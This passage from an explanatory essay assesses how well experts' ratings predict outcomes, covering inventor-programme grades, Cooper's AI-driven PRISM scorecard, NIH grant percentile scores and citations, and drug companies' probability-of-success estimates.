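Åstebro and Koehler also conclude that the experts over-predicted success. Because the centre gave grades rather than probabilities, Åstebro and Koehler inferred the probabilities by fitting a statistical model to the experts' verdicts. They treated the model's estimate of an idea's chance of getting a C or better as the experts' forecast that it would reach the market. These forecasts were too high overall and too extreme. The experts marked down ideas with uncertain demand or difficult development, but not by enough. Åstebro and Koehler think this was because analysts compared each idea with a few similar ones in the library and never counted how often ideas in the library succeeded.

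This finding is less solid than the one about ranking. A C rating came with a warning about modest returns, and an analyst who gave one may not have expected the idea to reach the market. Before seeing any figures, the senior analyst expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, close to the 11% that reached the market.

They propose that an organisation look up how often past projects with each grade succeeded and use that percentage as the forecast, so that a B from this programme would mean a 24% chance of success. The percentages from the first sample would have predicted 33 successes among the ideas of 1994–2001. There were 40, which is good calibration for such a crude method.

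The ranking itself held up less well. In the later period, 81.1% of the experts' predictions were correct, which Åstebro and Koehler describe as still accurate, but always predicting failure would have been correct 91.4% of the time. The experts favoured only 14 of the 40 ideas that succeeded, or 35%, down from 75%. The correlation between their predictions and the outcomes fell from 0.38 to about 0.15. They had almost stopped giving A's and E's, and 82% of ideas got a D, so the grades could no longer distinguish much between ideas.

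As a result, the look-up table would have had a Brier score of 0.080 in the later period, no better than the 0.079 from predicting the earlier base rate of 10.7% for every idea. The survey response rate fell from 75% to 61%, which may explain part of the decline. Still, the 71% figure for A-rated ideas is incomplete without the results from the next eight years, when the sample included two A-rated ideas and neither reached the market.

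### Simple models of the experts

Since the experts rated every criterion before giving an overall grade, Åstebro and Koehler could check what the experts' overall judgment added to the ratings. They built a model that used ten of the criteria to predict the experts' verdicts. It reproduced 503 of the 559 verdicts and predicted the outcomes almost as well as the experts did (78.2% against 78.9%). In the 56 cases where the model and the experts disagreed, about one idea in ten succeeded, whether the experts had judged it favorably or not, so the experts' departures from their usual pattern seem to have been noise.

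A second model predicted the outcomes directly and used only four criteria: profitability, development risk, patent or similar protection, and whether the invention worked better than the alternatives. It got 80.5% right in the first sample but only 66.2% in the later one, while the model of the experts fell to 72.0%. The experts themselves got 81.1% right in the later sample, but they had also begun giving good grades much less often. That automatically raises accuracy when more than 90% of ideas fail, so their higher score doesn't show that they had become better at predicting success than the models.

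Both models add up weighted ratings, which isn't quite how the analysts described their reasoning. *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006) tried a rule that counts good and bad ratings separately and requires an idea to pass on both counts. With invented limits of at least ten good ratings and no more than two bad ones, an idea with fifteen good and four bad would fail, while one with eleven good and one bad would pass despite its smaller surplus of good ratings. Like the Dutch minimums, the rule prevents strengths from fully compensating for flaws.

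The counting rule matched 91.8% of the forecasts that the experts had got right, and predicted 86.0% of outcomes correctly for ideas from a different period. The first figure suggests that the analysts' final step was simple. The second is hard to judge without knowing how many successes the rule found, because about nine in ten of the programme's ideas failed. Someone must still rate the 37 criteria before the rule can be applied, and much of the experts' skill may be in making those ratings.

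### PRISM

Cooper's newest scoring model, PRISM, uses AI to rate projects. In *AI-PRISM* (2025), he says he created it by asking Perplexity Pro, a service that combines AI models with web search, to review the research on why new products succeed or fail and build a scoring model from it. The model has seven weighted factors divided into 20 sub-questions. A project team uploads its business case, and the AI searches online for more information, rates the project from 0 to 10 on each sub-question and converts the total into a probability of success. In early trials the AI relied too heavily on the team's summary, so Cooper changed the instructions to make it search more widely.

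He argues that companies need the help because about 80% of their decisions to go ahead with a product turn out wrong, so a coin toss would do better. The 80% figure doesn't show this, because a coin toss would also approve half of the projects the company rejected, most of which may have been worse. In the Canadian programme, 70% of the ideas the experts favoured failed to reach the market, but 89% of ideas picked by coin toss would have failed.

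In *Predicting New Product Success with AI*, Cooper tested PRISM on 13 disguised real projects, running it ten times on each. The AI's scores for the same project had an average standard deviation of 5.7%, compared with 17.5% for the managers who had rated those projects. To test validity, he gave the projects to a second AI model, DeepSeek, whose predictions matched the first AI's almost perfectly (*R*² of 96.8%, a correlation of 0.98). The managers' ratings agreed much less with either AI (*R*² of 28% to 32%).

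These figures all measure agreement between ratings, not project outcomes. The two AI models used the same PRISM scorecard and had probably learned from much of the same published material, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Cooper infers that the managers' ratings were less valid than the AI's, but the disagreement alone can't show which side was wrong. He also calls the managers less discriminating because their scores clustered around 65 out of 100, but a narrower spread needn't mean worse discrimination, as the ten-project example with Lena and Ruth showed.

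Cooper considers it impractical to wait for real outcomes, because a product's commercial results may take five years or more and companies will cancel some projects before launch. Running PRISM on old products wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI model may already have information on how they turned out. Cooper's original respondents also knew the results when they filled in their questionnaires. The publisher's summary of Cooper (2025), in *A New AI Model Shows Promise in Predicting New Product Success*, describes the system as "still in early stages". A company using PRISM could save each score on the day of the decision and compare it with the outcome later. It could start fairly soon with whether products reach the market, since the Canadian inventions that did so took about a year and a half on average.

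## Peer review scores and the results of research grants

The Canadian inventor study followed only about a thousand ideas, but it included those that the analysts had advised against. The largest study of research grants covers more than 130,000 projects, all of them funded by NIH, so the debate is mostly about how much anyone can learn from the scores of funded projects alone.

### Percentiles and the funding line

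The R01 is NIH's main grant for a single research project. Ranking R01 applications by percentile makes those scored by a harsh panel comparable with those scored by a lenient one. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 8th percentile is in about the top 8%.

Each NIH institute then decides what to fund from its own budget. Until recently, about half of them set a payline, a percentile up to which they normally funded every application, according to NIH's 2025 announcement of a new funding strategy. An institute could still decline to fund an application inside the payline or fund one outside it.

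NIH's funding cutoff has become much stricter. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous scientist who has long blogged about NIH, cites NIH data showing that the agency funded virtually every application up to about the 9th percentile in earlier years, but only up to the 4th in fiscal 2025. The overall success rate fell from about 20% to 13% over the same period. Much of the drop came from NIH paying for more of its multi-year grants up front, which left less money for new ones. At the National Cancer Institute, the success rate fell from 14% to 9% in a single year. NIH now turns down many applications that its review panels ranked in the top tenth.

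### Li and Agha's 137,215 grants

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) collected the results of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that built on them. The table shows how much worse a grant did, on average, if its peer review percentile was one standard deviation (about ten points) worse.

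| What the comparison holds constant | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's past publications and citations | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

The second row adjusts for older grants having had longer to collect citations and for some fields citing more than others. The third removes what a reviewer could have learned from the applicant's publication list. The last adds information about prestige and experience writing proposals, and the estimates hardly change. Reviewers could still be responding to a kind of reputation that these variables miss, but it would have to have little to do with publications, past grants or the applicant's institution.

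The scores were better at predicting the most influential papers. Grants with a percentile score one standard deviation worse produced 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, 22% fewer in the top 0.1%, and 14% fewer patents. Most of this difference came from grants with the very best scores. Grants near the 0th percentile produced about one more top-0.1% paper for every 20 grants than those near the 10th, enough to double the average because such papers are so rare. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was one paper for every 2,500 grants.

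The economist Pierre Azoulay, who was not involved, told The Scientist that NIH was "doing a pretty good job".

### The same data, one grant at a time

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed these data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because applications with worse scores are now rarely funded. Each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, but percentiles accounted for only 0.78% of the variation in citations between grants.

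They also tested how well the percentile separated grants with above-median citations from the rest. The result was 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with the pairs in the example of Ruth and Omar, this means that the more-cited grant has the better percentile in about 54% of pairs, counting ties as half. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible, 17% had no citations at all. (Some of these may have led to papers that didn't acknowledge the grant, which the data would miss.)

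Fang and colleagues imagine that NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose them by percentile. They calculate that a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. Even that seems too high, because the more-cited half had an average percentile of 9.2 and the less-cited half 9.9, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 in each, which implies a chance of about 53%.

Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers can't tell which good applications will be most productive. They suggest that panels simply identify the best 20%, and that NIH choose among those by lottery or by its own priorities.

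### How both can be right

The two results fit together once the slope is separated from the scatter around it. When a straight line describes the relationship, the size of the correlation is:

correlation = slope × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of outcomes)

Fang and colleagues found a slope of 9.6 citations per percentile point, and their percentiles have a standard deviation of about 5.6. Li and Agha report that the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. The correlation between percentile and citations should therefore be about 9.6 × 5.6 / 574, or 0.094. Its square is 0.009, close to the 0.0078 that Fang and colleagues report. Over ten percentile points, the slope amounts to 96 citations, a third of what the average grant receives. But individual grants differ by so much more than this that the percentile explains less than 1% of the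 variance in citations.

Percentile scores are more reliable for comparing large groups of grants than for comparing two. Of two grants ten points apart, the one with the better percentile would receive more citations only about 54% of the time. With 100 grants at each of the two percentiles, the better-scored group would have the higher total about 88% of the time, and with 1,000 at each it would almost always have the higher total. An applicant who just missed the funding cutoff has good reason to feel unlucky, but NIH funds thousands of grants, so even this weak signal is useful to it. If it could fund only half of these 102,740 grants, choosing the better-scored half instead of a random half would add about 48 citations per grant, or a sixth of the average. Judging by Li and Agha's table, about three-quarters of that gain comes from information that wasn't in the applicant's record.

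Fang and colleagues go too far when they call most applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles "indistinguishable" by citations. They found no significant difference between neighbouring percentiles in this range. But with roughly 4,900 grants at each percentile, the averages for two neighbours will typically differ by about 12 citations through chance alone, more than the 9.6-citation difference they were looking for. Failing to detect a difference between the 7th and 8th percentiles also doesn't show that the 5th and 15th are equal.

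However, Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than all the others, which matches Li and Agha's finding that the slope is steepest at the very top. The slope through the rest of the range is therefore probably shallower than 9.6, and scores there would be even closer to chance at picking the better of two grants. A few giant successes can distort a correlation based on raw citation counts, but they don't explain the weak result, because the 0.54 depends only on whether each grant was above or below the median and is just as weak.

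### Smaller studies

Earlier studies had found no relationship between review scores and grant results. Fang and colleagues describe a study of more than 400 renewal grants at NIH's institute for general medical sciences and another of 1,492 grants at its National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). If the true correlation is about 0.09, a study of 400 grants will fail to detect it more often than not, so the first study is weak evidence against a relationship. The NHLBI study is stronger evidence, because a sample of 1,492 would fail to detect such a correlation only about 8% of the time.

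The choice of outcome may be part of the reason. In *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, a follow-up from NHLBI, Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014) point out that the first study did not adjust citation counts for field, type of article or year. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, a larger analysis of the institute's grants, instead compared each article with others of the same type, topic and year. It covered 6,873 new cardiovascular grants from 1980 to 2011, and this time better percentiles were modestly associated with results.

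These grants led to 62,468 articles, 22% of which were among the most-cited tenth of comparable articles. That is more than twice the normal share, so NHLBI was clearly funding good research. But it isn't evidence that the panels chose well, because the applicants may already have been ahead of their field and the money will have helped them.

Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied a biomedical programme outside the usual NIH system that made 227 awards between 1999 and 2006. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, where most of the researchers worked, ran the programme's review panels. Review scores accounted for 44% of the variation in citations.

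But the 44% describes averages. Gallo and colleagues put grants with identical scores into 21 groups, averaged the citations in each group and fitted a line through the averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between grants that are due to luck. They also compared individual grants with better and worse scores, and the statistics they report imply that this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in citations. The difference in citations was still statistically significant. Grant size probably doesn't explain it, because budgets were only weakly related to scores and citations.

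Thirty percent of the grants produced 89% of the citation impact. Gallo and colleagues left out one grant whose citation impact was so high that they feared it would create a false trend. Reviewers had rated it highly, at 1.3 on a scale where 1.0 is best. Leaving it out was a reasonable statistical precaution, but a funder would care about that grant more than almost any other.

### Small energy companies, winners and losers

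These studies all cover only funded projects. The US Department of Energy's grants to small businesses allow a better comparison, because patent offices and the Census Bureau keep records on firms whether or not they win. Howell (2019) used 5,021 ranked applications to the department's energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil energy programmes, from 428 competitions held between 1995 and 2013.

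A typical competition had about 11 applicants for one or two first-stage grants, worth up to $150,000 each in 2013. Department officials ranked the applicants on their technical approach, their ability to do the work cost-effectively and their likely commercial impact. The officials relied partly on written reviews by scientists at national laboratories, universities and companies. A separate office decided how many applicants to fund, so the officials didn't know where the cutoff would be.

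Howell compared firms ranked just above and just below the funding cutoff to estimate the effect of the grants, then checked whether rank predicted anything beyond that effect. Rank was "entirely uninformative about outcomes". On average, firms that narrowly missed a grant did no better afterwards than firms the officials had ranked well below them.

The grant itself raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250%, its revenue by 15% and its number of employees by 19%. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the work, found that winning increased a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Because of these effects, simply comparing winners with losers would have made the officials look like excellent judges. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), finds it unlikely that the grant had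 its effect because investors treated it as a sign of quality.

The strongest predictor of a firm's rank was how many small-business grants it had already won from other agencies. Each of these earlier grants reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20%, so the officials tended to favour firms whose patenting would benefit least from the money. A ranking that predicts which applicants will be most successful may not predict how much difference a grant will make to them, and a funder may care more about that difference.

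The finding about rank has some limitations. The outcomes were measured for the whole firm and may have nothing to do with the proposed project. More than half of the applications came from firms with no later patents, so patents are a crude measure of differences between applications. The ranked lists also seem to include only applicants that officials considered fundable, so the study tests how well officials ranked acceptable proposals, not whether they were right to exclude the others.

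### Rejecting poor proposals and ordering good ones

People on both sides of the NIH dispute often assume that panels can recognise bad proposals even if they can't rank good ones. Fang and colleagues say there is general agreement on this. It's plausible, since a knowledgeable reader can often see that an experiment won't answer its question. But the grant studies have hardly tested it, because funders rarely pay for proposals that the panel considers seriously flawed. Range restriction, which Lindner and Nakamura stressed, is therefore most severe for these proposals.

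Park, Lee and Kim's *Project Selection in NIH* provides a little evidence, as it found that the stimulus projects of 2009 did somewhat worse than regular grants. But NHLBI, for example, raised its funding cutoff only from the 15th percentile to the 25th, or to the 35th for early-career researchers. It also looked for extra projects that could make significant advances with a two-year grant, and shorter grants may lead to fewer papers whatever the quality of the project. A similar study of NIH's small-business grants, which Gowder summarises, found that 479 first-choice companies performed about the same as, or slightly better than, 19 funded with stimulus money, but 19 companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

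Li and Agha tested directly whether reviewers weed out weak projects and found no evidence of it among funded grants. Grants with better percentile scores did not produce fewer papers in the least-cited 20%, and they produced slightly more in the least-cited half. Reviewers improved on predictions from the applicant's record by spotting potential hits. This is the reverse of the usual assumption that reviewers are better at weeding out bad projects, but the study did not test whether they can identify hopeless proposals, since those were not funded.

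The best evidence that experts can recognise poor projects therefore still comes from the Canadian inventor programme. Inventions by members of the public probably vary much more in quality than proposals by professional scientists, so a grant panel may have fewer obviously poor proposals to reject.

### NIH moves away from scores

NIH has begun to rely less on exact scores. From the January 2026 funding round, its institutes can no longer use paylines and must weigh reviews together with health priorities, the applicant's career stage, geographic balance and the budget. The August 2026 proposal to replace reported scores with three category labels would go further. NIH proposes this partly because scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability", and the working group behind the proposal reviewed research on how well scores predict results. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed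 Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) adds that the categories are deliberately large to avoid accidentally creating new paylines. In remarks published by NIH (2026), Jon Lorsch, its deputy director for extramural research, says the new strategy increases the importance of peer review.

AIBS (2026), which ran the panels in Gallo and colleagues' study, accepts that scores are imperfect but argues that they are far more useful than no information. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) concedes that scores may not distinguish between two closely ranked applications, but says that the gap between the top and bottom of a group can still matter.

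The citation data support the society's argument. The label "most competitive" would cover the 1st through 25th percentiles, hiding the differences at the very top, where scores predict most. If an institute can fund 13% of its applications and goes strictly by percentile, its grants will average a percentile of about 6.5. If it instead picks at random from the top quarter, they will average about 12.5. At Li and Agha's unadjusted rate of 2% fewer citations per point, that six-point difference would mean about 11% fewer citations. Reporting percentiles in bands of about five points would keep staff from treating the 8th and 9th as different while still showing the gap between the 2nd and the 22nd.

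NIH staff wouldn't pick at random, and their judgment might make up the loss. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentiles worse than 50 and can only have won funding as exceptions. These did better than their scores suggested, so staff seem to have chosen them well. But someone at NIH presumably had strong reasons to support these few applications, and staff may not do as well if they choose most of the portfolio this way. The blogger DrugMonkey, who served on a review panel, suspects that they are already choosing most of it this way, after looking up which of the panel's applications from one 2026 round won funding. Few did, and the blogger remembered some of those as having unremarkable scores.

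In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) wants NIH to instead publish the full scores of every application, funded or not. Marcum also supports a central marketplace where other agencies and charities could find highly rated proposals that NIH had turned down. If these funders supported enough of the proposals, researchers could compare the NIH scores with the results of the projects.

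## Drug companies' estimates of a project's chance of success

Drug companies estimate each project's chance of success as a percentage. Anyone with a company's records could check whether about 30% of the drugs it gave a 30% chance succeeded. Companies seldom release those records, so most of the public evidence on such forecasts comes from doctors who ran or followed clinical trials.

### From an industry rate to a valuation

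A team usually starts with how often comparable drugs have passed each remaining phase. Take a drug that is ready for phase II. In 2011–2020, 28.9% of projects in phase II moved on to phase III, 57.8% of those in phase III led to an application for approval, and regulators approved 90.6% of applications, according to the US trade association BIO. Multiplying these rates gives the drug's chance of approval:

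0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.151

Each rate has to be the chance of passing for drugs that passed all the earlier phases, or the multiplication doesn't work.

The team then adjusts for what it knows about this drug. Suppose it plans to enrol only the patients most likely to respond, and so raises its estimate of the chance of success in phase II to 40%. The estimated overall chance of success then rises from 15.1% to 20.9%.

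The company uses the result to value the project. Suppose the drug would be worth $700 million if approved, phase II costs $50 million, and phase III costs $200 million, which the company pays only if phase II succeeds. At the industry rate, the expected reward is $106 million and the expected cost is $108 million, so the project loses about $2 million. At the team's 40% for phase II, the expected reward is $147 million and the expected cost is $130 million, a gain of $17 million, so the team's adjustment decides whether the project goes ahead.

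An error in the estimated success rate of one phase changes the estimated overall chance of success by the same proportion, so an error of a given number of percentage points matters most in phases with low success rates. Overestimating the phase II rate by ten percentage points raises the overall estimate by 35%, while the same error in phase III raises it by 17%. A team that makes both errors overestimates the overall chance by 58%.

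The standard valuation method doesn't specify how much passing a trial should raise a drug's estimated chance of success. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025) compares two drugs that have passed phase II, one in a trial that could barely distinguish a good drug from a useless one and the other in a much more informative trial. The second drug's estimated chance of success should rise more.

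Different methods can produce very different estimates for the same drug. ZS, a consultancy that sells such estimates, compared estimates from machine learning with those from an older method for 64 leukaemia drugs. The two estimates differed by more than 30 percentage points for 40% of the phase II drugs.

### Success rates are averages of past projects

A PTS is a forecast for one drug, but forecasters sometimes use the past success rate of a whole group of drugs as the PTS for each. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* gives every such therapy in phase I a 10.8% chance of approval and every one in phase III a 44.1% chance. This is a sensible way to predict how many therapies will reach patients, but, like Omar's constant 30%, it can't help a company choose among its phase I therapies.

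The most widely used success rates come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) used it for 2003–2011, and BIO used it for the next two periods in the table. Citeline, which sells the database, published the latest figures in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024).

| Period | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Approval | All phases |
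|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64.5% | 32.4% | 60.1% | 83.2% | 10.4% |
| 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 58.1% | 85.3% | 9.6% |
| 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 6.7% |

The decline is probably real, because all four rows use the same database. Most of it happened in phase I. A company that still used the oldest rates would start with an estimate about 55% too high for a new phase I drug.

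"Success" in this table means moving to the next phase. A company may drop a promising drug because it has run out of money or changed strategy, and the drug then counts as a failure. The rates may therefore understate how often drugs work. But Hampson and colleagues suspect that companies citing "strategic reasons" for stopping sometimes stopped because of poor results.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, put the overall success rate at 13.8% for 2000–2015 and the phase II rate at 58.3%, nearly twice the figures in the table. They analysed 406,038 trial records on more than 21,000 compounds. If a drug appeared in phase III with no record of phase II, they assumed it had passed phase II. This corrects an error if the trial took place and its record is missing, but it adds a success for a trial that never happened if the company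 skipped phase II.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a project and where counting starts. Hay and colleagues found a rate of 10.4% when they counted each disease a company tests a drug against as a separate project, and 15.3% when they counted only the main disease. The rate is lower when counted from the first animal safety tests. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an industry figure of 4.9% from that point, which works out at about 7.5% from the first human dose.

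Even studies of similar years can report very different success rates. Knowledge Portal describes an analysis of 1989–2002 by Abrantes-Metz and colleagues that found an overall rate of 26.4%, whereas Kola and Landis found about 11% for much of the same period.

Rates also vary by disease and by company. In 2006–2015, psychiatric drugs had a 6.2% chance of getting from phase I to approval, against 9.6% for all drugs, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. Among 18 large companies, the rate in 2006–2022 averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% to 23%. A team that wants to base its estimate on a high published rate can therefore usually find one.

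### Few companies have published their record

Eli Lilly has the longest public record. Its standing panel estimates projects' probabilities of success, and compared its forecasts with outcomes for 20 years, according to Strategic Decisions Group's *Toward Superforecasting*. The consultancy rates the results far above those of most business forecasters, but it gives no figures and was promoting a webinar with the panel's leaders. Those leaders have since evaluated 26 years of forecasts in *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025). Even an excellent record at Lilly would be weak evidence about companies where project teams estimate their own chances of success.

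GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) designed its phase III trials to have 90% power and treated that as their probability of success, although success rates across the industry were much lower. Power is the chance of a statistically significant result if the drug works as well as the company assumed, so it leaves out the possibility that the drug works less well or not at all. GSK found this problem without checking individual forecasts and switched to estimates that include this uncertainty, as *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* recounts. Other companies have probably made the same mistake, since *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* describes using power this way as traditional.

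In one published case, experts forecast the outcome of the final trials of an asthma drug before the trials ended. Their judgments agreed well with the results, but one drug is not enough to assess calibration.

Companies have reason to keep their estimates private, because a published estimate would show competitors and investors what a company thinks of its drug. Hampson and colleagues disguised details of the drug they used as an example, even though their paper was about statistical methods.

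Having few finished projects also makes it hard for a company to check its forecasts. If its forecasts average 60% but only half of its drugs will succeed in the long run, the forecasts are ten points too high. With 25 finished projects, chance alone will typically move the observed success rate about ten points from 50%, which is as large as the error the company is trying to detect. With 100 projects, the typical difference falls to five points, but most companies need many years to finish that many.

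### Forecasts by the doctors who run trials

Researchers can get around this secrecy by asking the doctors in charge of publicly registered trials for forecasts. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. The 740 who replied estimated the probability that their own trial would produce a significant result in favour of the treatment, recruit enough patients and finish on time.

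| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score | Score for the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25 on all three questions. The investigators only matched that score when forecasting their trial's result, and they did much worse on the other two questions. Their poor forecasts of the schedule are surprising, because they had already planned the trials and were about to run them.

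But in about 76% of pairs of a positive and a negative trial, the positive trial's investigator gave the higher probability. Like Ruth, the investigators ranked the trials well but were overconfident. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that poor calibration added 0.064 to the Brier score. Correcting the probabilities without changing their order could therefore have lowered the score to about 0.19, clearly better than predicting the base rate.

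The investigators had little to gain from exaggerating in a short email survey, so at least some of their optimism was probably sincere. The low response rate makes the exact figures uncertain. Most of the trials had no commercial sponsor, and a drug company's phase III team may have better data than these investigators did.

Experts who weren't involved in the trials made the opposite error. McGill University's *How well can you predict the outcome of clinical trials?* (2018) found, in early results for more than a dozen cancer trials, that experts' forecasts were inaccurate and, if anything, too pessimistic. In a larger published test, 137 oncologists each forecast five randomised trials in their own specialty. On average, they gave a trial a 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% of the trials were positive.

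The oncologists' forecasts were close to the right level overall, but they could hardly tell which trials would succeed. In pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, they gave the successful one the higher probability only 52% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Averaging their forecasts improved the score to 0.25 but did not improve their ranking of the trials. A simple algorithm based on past success rates scored 0.19. When 40% of trials succeed, giving every trial the same probability can score no better than 0.24, so the algorithm must have given different kinds of trial different probabilities.

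With about 15 trials, an algorithm could do this well partly by luck. The investigators' 76% and the oncologists' 52% are also not directly comparable, because the investigators' trials ranged from early drug studies to behavioural treatments, and such varied trials are easier to tell apart than randomised trials for a few types of cancer. Still, both results suggest starting from a success rate that fits the type of trial. A company can then use its team's knowledge to rank projects without assuming the team's percentages are accurate.

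### Why the estimates run high

When a project must reach a minimum value, its team can work out what chance of success it needs to estimate. In the worked example, the project breaks even when the estimated chance of success in phase II is 30%. A team that believes the chance is 27% needs to add only three percentage points, and nobody could prove that 30% is wrong. *The path to 100%*, a consultant's opinion piece, reports "an awful lot of gaming" to make the numbers come out as people want, and says that companies have no feedback loop to expose it.

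Teams also have to believe in their projects. Shaywitz (2024), in *What If You Can't Pick Winners in R&D?*, writes that struggling teams tend to argue they are six months from a breakthrough, when in six months they may be worse off. Nobody can reliably tell which will happen, and a team that stops gives up years of work. Senior managers can add to the pressure. Daniel Skovronsky, Lilly's head of research, said that Lilly and other companies used to advance drugs with shaky data because the drugs filled a commercial need. These drugs generally failed later, in more expensive trials.

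Even a company with honest teams would overestimate the projects it selects. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Product Development* (2019), Gary Summers imagines three projects that are each worth $100 million. The company's estimates are right on average but typically miss by $75 million. If it picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will average $163 million. The same happens with estimated probabilities of success, because the highest estimates tend to be those with the largest upward errors. Summers's simulations suggest that companies overvalue the drugs they send into phase III by 25–45% for this reason.

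Summers's remedy is to move every estimate towards the average for similar drugs:

new estimate = *w* × class average + (1 − *w*) × original estimate

The weight *w* is the share of the variation in past estimates that was noise. Summers puts it at 67–76% for profit forecasts made just after phase II. If the same held for PTS, a team's estimate of 50% for a drug in a class that averages 30% would be adjusted to about 36%. The adjustment corrects for selection and limits what a team can gain by inflating its estimate. It also takes account of the base rate, which the analysts in the Canadian inventor programme neglected.

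Lilly's standing panel deals more directly with advocacy, because the same people assess many projects and see how their forecasts turn out. A company could have such a panel set the estimate by starting from the industry rate and giving a written reason for each adjustment.

Shaywitz doubts that drug companies' estimates of a project's chance of success help much and calls them "falsely precise". Millennium, for example, gave no value to the future cancer drug bortezomib when it bought the company developing it. But a few big misses can't show whether a company's probabilities are calibrated, since one in ten of the drugs rated at 10% should succeed. The examples are also mostly about how much a drug would earn, rather than whether it would work. Shaywitz argues more convincingly that a drug's chances aren't fixed. A team can improve them by finding a better dose or the right patients, so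 a low estimate may make failure more likely if it leads managers to give the project too few resources.

### Novartis's method step by step

Hampson and colleagues try to replace the team's loose adjustment with a calculation. They use a Bayesian method, starting with a belief about how well the drug works and revising it as data arrive. Their example is a Novartis drug for a heart, metabolic or kidney condition. They made the estimate after phase III had started but before it had produced results.

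1. The analysts find success rates for similar projects. They fitted statistical models to 7,956 industry projects from 2007–2018, using features such as disease area and type of molecule. For this drug, the models gave 70% for phase III and 88% for approval.

2. They turn the industry rates into a starting belief about the drug's effect. It is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on no effect and the other on the effect the company hopes for. The analysts choose the weights so that simulated trials succeed as often as real ones. Here the weights were 23% for no effect and 77% for the hoped-for effect.

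3. They update this belief with the phase II results. A large trial shifts it more than a small one, which answers the question of how far to adjust. The starting belief also guards against lucky results, since companies mostly continue with drugs that looked good in phase II. An earlier proposal, based on Pfizer's projects, was to cut every phase II effect by 10%, but luck inflates the results of small trials more than those of large ones.

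4. If phase III will measure something else, experts estimate how the two measures are related. This drug's earlier trial had measured a biomarker, a biological sign of the disease, while phase III would count clinical events and deaths. Four Novartis experts considered three possible effects on the biomarker. For each one, they spread 25 chips, worth 4% each, over the possible effects on patients.

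5. The analysts simulate the phase III trial, in this case 40,000 times. The result was statistically significant in 57% of the simulations. In 50%, the drug also had a large enough effect and showed a favourable trend on deaths.

6. They multiply by the chance that no serious safety problem stops the project. This was 96%, which lowered the estimate to 48%.

7. They multiply by the chance that regulators approve the drug and health systems pay for it. The team rated five remaining risks as low, medium or high, and rated one of them medium. To convert such ratings into probabilities, Novartis had asked senior staff how many of 100 imaginary projects with the same ratings would fail, and used 30 of their replies. The chance for this drug came to 80%, so the final estimate was 38%.

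Multiplying the industry rates for phase III and approval would have given 62%. The 38% figure is lower partly because it also depends on the drug's effects being strong enough for health systems to pay for it.

The model estimated a 99.8% chance that the drug would improve the biomarker in phase III, but only a 57% chance of a significant clinical benefit. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the experts' views on how the biomarker relates to patients' health. Three of the four experts belonged to the project team, so the estimates may still be too optimistic, but the intermediate figures help a manager see where optimism might have affected them. Hampson and colleagues believe from their pilot work that the estimates are more accurate, but they don't compare a set of estimates with actual results.

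### Human genetic evidence

Genetic evidence is a better reason than general enthusiasm for a team to raise its estimate. Some people inherit a variant that makes a gene less active, which is much like a small trial of a drug that blocks the protein made by that gene. If they get a certain disease less often, the drug may protect other people too.

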